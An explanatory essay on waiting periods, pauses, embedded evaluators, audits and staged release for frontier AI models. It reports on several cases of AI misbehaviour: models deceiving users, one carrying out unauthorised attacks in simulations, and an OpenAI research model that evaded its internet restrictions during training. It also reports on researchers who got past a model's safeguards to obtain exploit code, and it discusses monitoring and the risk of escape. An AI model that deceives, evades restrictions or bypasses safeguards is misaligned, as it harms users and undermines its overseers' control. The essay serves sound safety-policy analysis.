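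GPT-6.1 Astra shows how this approach can fail. Although it is numbered like a small update to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that it deceived users more often. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had earlier found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A one-week study therefore needs to include tests of what a model is inclined to do. Most of these can run automatically, so leaving them out would save little time.

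If a company releases only every second model, it can study each released model fully without adding a second team, but customers wait longer for improvements and rivals may get ahead. The company may still use the unreleased models internally, where they can cause harm, so they would need at least a short review like the one Mythos Preview received.

Overlapping the studies seems the soundest choice if there are enough testers, because every model gets a full study. Otherwise, short studies could work for models closely related to a fully tested one, provided the developer extends a short study to a full one after a bad result.

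### What each waiting period is for

Companies and governments introduced or proposed several waiting periods in 2026. They come before different events, so their lengths can't be compared directly.

| Period | What has to wait | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Wide use of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic | Check that the model won't damage the company's systems | Completed in February 2026 |
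| Up to 30 days | Access for a developer's other trusted partners | Let the US government test cybersecurity abilities | Voluntary, under an order of June 2026 |
| At least six weeks | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Protect model weights and improve alignment | Voluntary, until January 2027 or later |
| 14 days | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Keep AI from speeding up its own development too much | Voluntary, announced in November 2026 |
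| 60 to 90 days, with possible extensions | The same kind of research | The same, with more time for people to study the model | Proposal for a US law |
| No fixed period | Training beyond an agreed capability limit | Let monitoring catch up | Proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist |

The US government's 30 days are a maximum. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's cybersecurity abilities are strong enough to qualify for the review. A developer that takes part gives government testers access before its other trusted partners. It doesn't have to wait the full 30 days or for the tests to finish, and the government can't block the release. The review covers cybersecurity and related national security risks, so a model could pass through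 it and still be inclined to deceive its users.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the 14-day rule on 30 November 2026. It deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better successors, which then do the same. The rule applies to each new model that "advances the frontier" and restricts only its use in research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research can start immediately. The rule doesn't require a wait before release, so Anthropic could in principle sell a model while keeping it out of its own capabilities research.

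The rule also limits the number of model generations per year, because each new model has to wait before it can help with the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Developers don't currently produce a new generation every two weeks, so the 14-day rule would matter mainly if AI greatly sped up research. Global News notes that Anthropic's period is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, though he said the company might lengthen it.

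Delaying a model's release doesn't protect the developer's own systems or others the model can reach before then. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If this alert fell under that rule, the teams missed the limit by about two hours.

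Developers could pass each of Jakub Pachocki's proposed capability limits only after their monitoring had reached a stated milestone, rather than on a set date. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the example of a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones, so it is hard to decide where to set the first limit. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

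### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, under the accord each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and a committee of the board oversees the results. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

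The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline and release several models before its auditor reported anything.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies for weeks or months. METR spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. It also ran a pilot review at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, and they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards,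 but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

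A developer that produces a new model every two weeks would have eight or nine after four months. Embedded evaluators can't study each one in depth, but they can examine the training and monitoring that the models share. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes this as one of Amodei's reasons for wanting embedded evaluators. Their evidence can carry over to later models if the developer keeps working the same way. But as in the FDA's pre-certification pilot, a good opinion of the developer can't replace tests of the individual product.

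Access also limits what evaluators can learn. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the terms weaker than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

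Evaluators have less influence over a release if they test the model afterward. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although findings from earlier evaluations had led Anthropic to change its safeguards. A later test can find the same weaknesses, but people may already be exploiting them.

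### Does a fixed period make sense?

How long a model needs to be tested depends on what is new about it and what the testers find. A smaller version of an existing model, with the same tools and safeguards, might need a few days, while a model with new abilities might need months because nobody has built suitable tests for it yet. If a law set 60 days for both, that would be too long for the first and might be too short for the second.

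A fixed period is still easier to check, because outsiders who know when it started can tell when it ends. A developer that promises to wait until its safeguards are good enough can decide for itself when that is. OpenAI paused training in September until it was "confident" about additional safeguards, according to Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. This kind of promise fits each model's needs better, but outsiders have to see the developer's evidence to tell whether it kept the promise.

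Amodei's proposal sets a minimum wait that a qualified agency can extend. A similar rule for a model's public release could set a short minimum wait and list the results the developer must have first. The wait should start when the final version is ready, and a substantial repair should restart it for the tests that the repair could affect. Otherwise a developer could use up most of the period on an early checkpoint.

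A fixed study period also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well. The model could sit untouched for 30 days, and a team with prepared tests might learn more in a week.

### Objections to pauses and delays

Critics doubt that outsiders can verify the voluntary pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The 14-day rule is similarly hard to verify, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and it has not promised to publish a log of how it uses each model.

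There is some evidence that the delay was real, though not of its exact dates. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. An embedded evaluator with access to the computing records could check both the delay and the 14 days.

Companies that delay releases also lose ground to their rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei described the company's delays as costly.

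This pressure can weaken safety rules as well as shorten release schedules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework includes a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer adjust its requirements after a rival's unsafe release. If several companies had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. A law covering every US developer would remove much of this problem within the country, but foreign competitors would remain. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

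Other critics worry about who would enforce such a law and which companies it would favor. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could stop it. Freedom Bunker reports that he also fears large companies would shape the rules and keep out new competitors. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised billions on the stock market can bear a wait of 60 to 90 days more easily than a small one trying to catch up.

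The danger of giving an agency too much power depends on the details of the law. Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let only the US Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. According to Tech Trenches, the department could have done so only over an immediate threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of losses above $1 billion. An agency that could extend a waiting period on its own would have far more discretion. A limit on the number of extensions, or a right to appeal to a court, would address part of Le Pogam's objection.

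Some critics think the proposed delays are too short. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what is necessary, so encouraging other companies to copy them won't be enough. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If they are right, a few weeks of testing can show that a model has a problem, but the research needed to solve it may take much longer.

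### Staged release

A developer can also keep studying a model after release by widening access in steps. Anthropic showed Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April 2026. It later expanded access to several hundred organisations that maintain important infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

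The partners could use Mythos Preview to repair flaws in their software before attackers had access to a similar model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2 at first because it didn't know what effects the model would have. Anthropic already knew of a specific danger with Mythos Preview. How much time staged release can provide also depends on how soon other developers catch up, and two students matched GPT-2's performance within months.

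Each stage produces evidence about real use, but early users may differ greatly from later ones. Suppose 300 partners use a model and none misuses it. By the 3/p rule, up to 1% of similar users might still misuse it, or 10,000 in a million. That limit doesn't apply to the general public, who haven't been vetted and some of whom will deliberately attack the safeguards. The partners' experience is therefore better evidence about the model's mistakes than about its misuse.

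Wider access can quickly reveal a weakness, as it did with Fable 5. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June, three days after the release, when it learned of the researchers' report. Anthropic suspended access that day and restored it on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls (Willison, 2026). Anthropic also found that many less capable models could do some of the same things, so the weakness may have added less danger than the suspension suggests.

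Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. Even a model that stays on computers the developer controls can cause harm that outlasts its withdrawal, for example by helping someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* considers harms as severe as an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Staged release can't provide acceptable evidence about such a harm, because the first failure would be the disaster itself. The developer has to rule it out before giving anyone outside access. If the model could escape or sabotage its surroundings, the developer also has to do this before using it widely inside the company.
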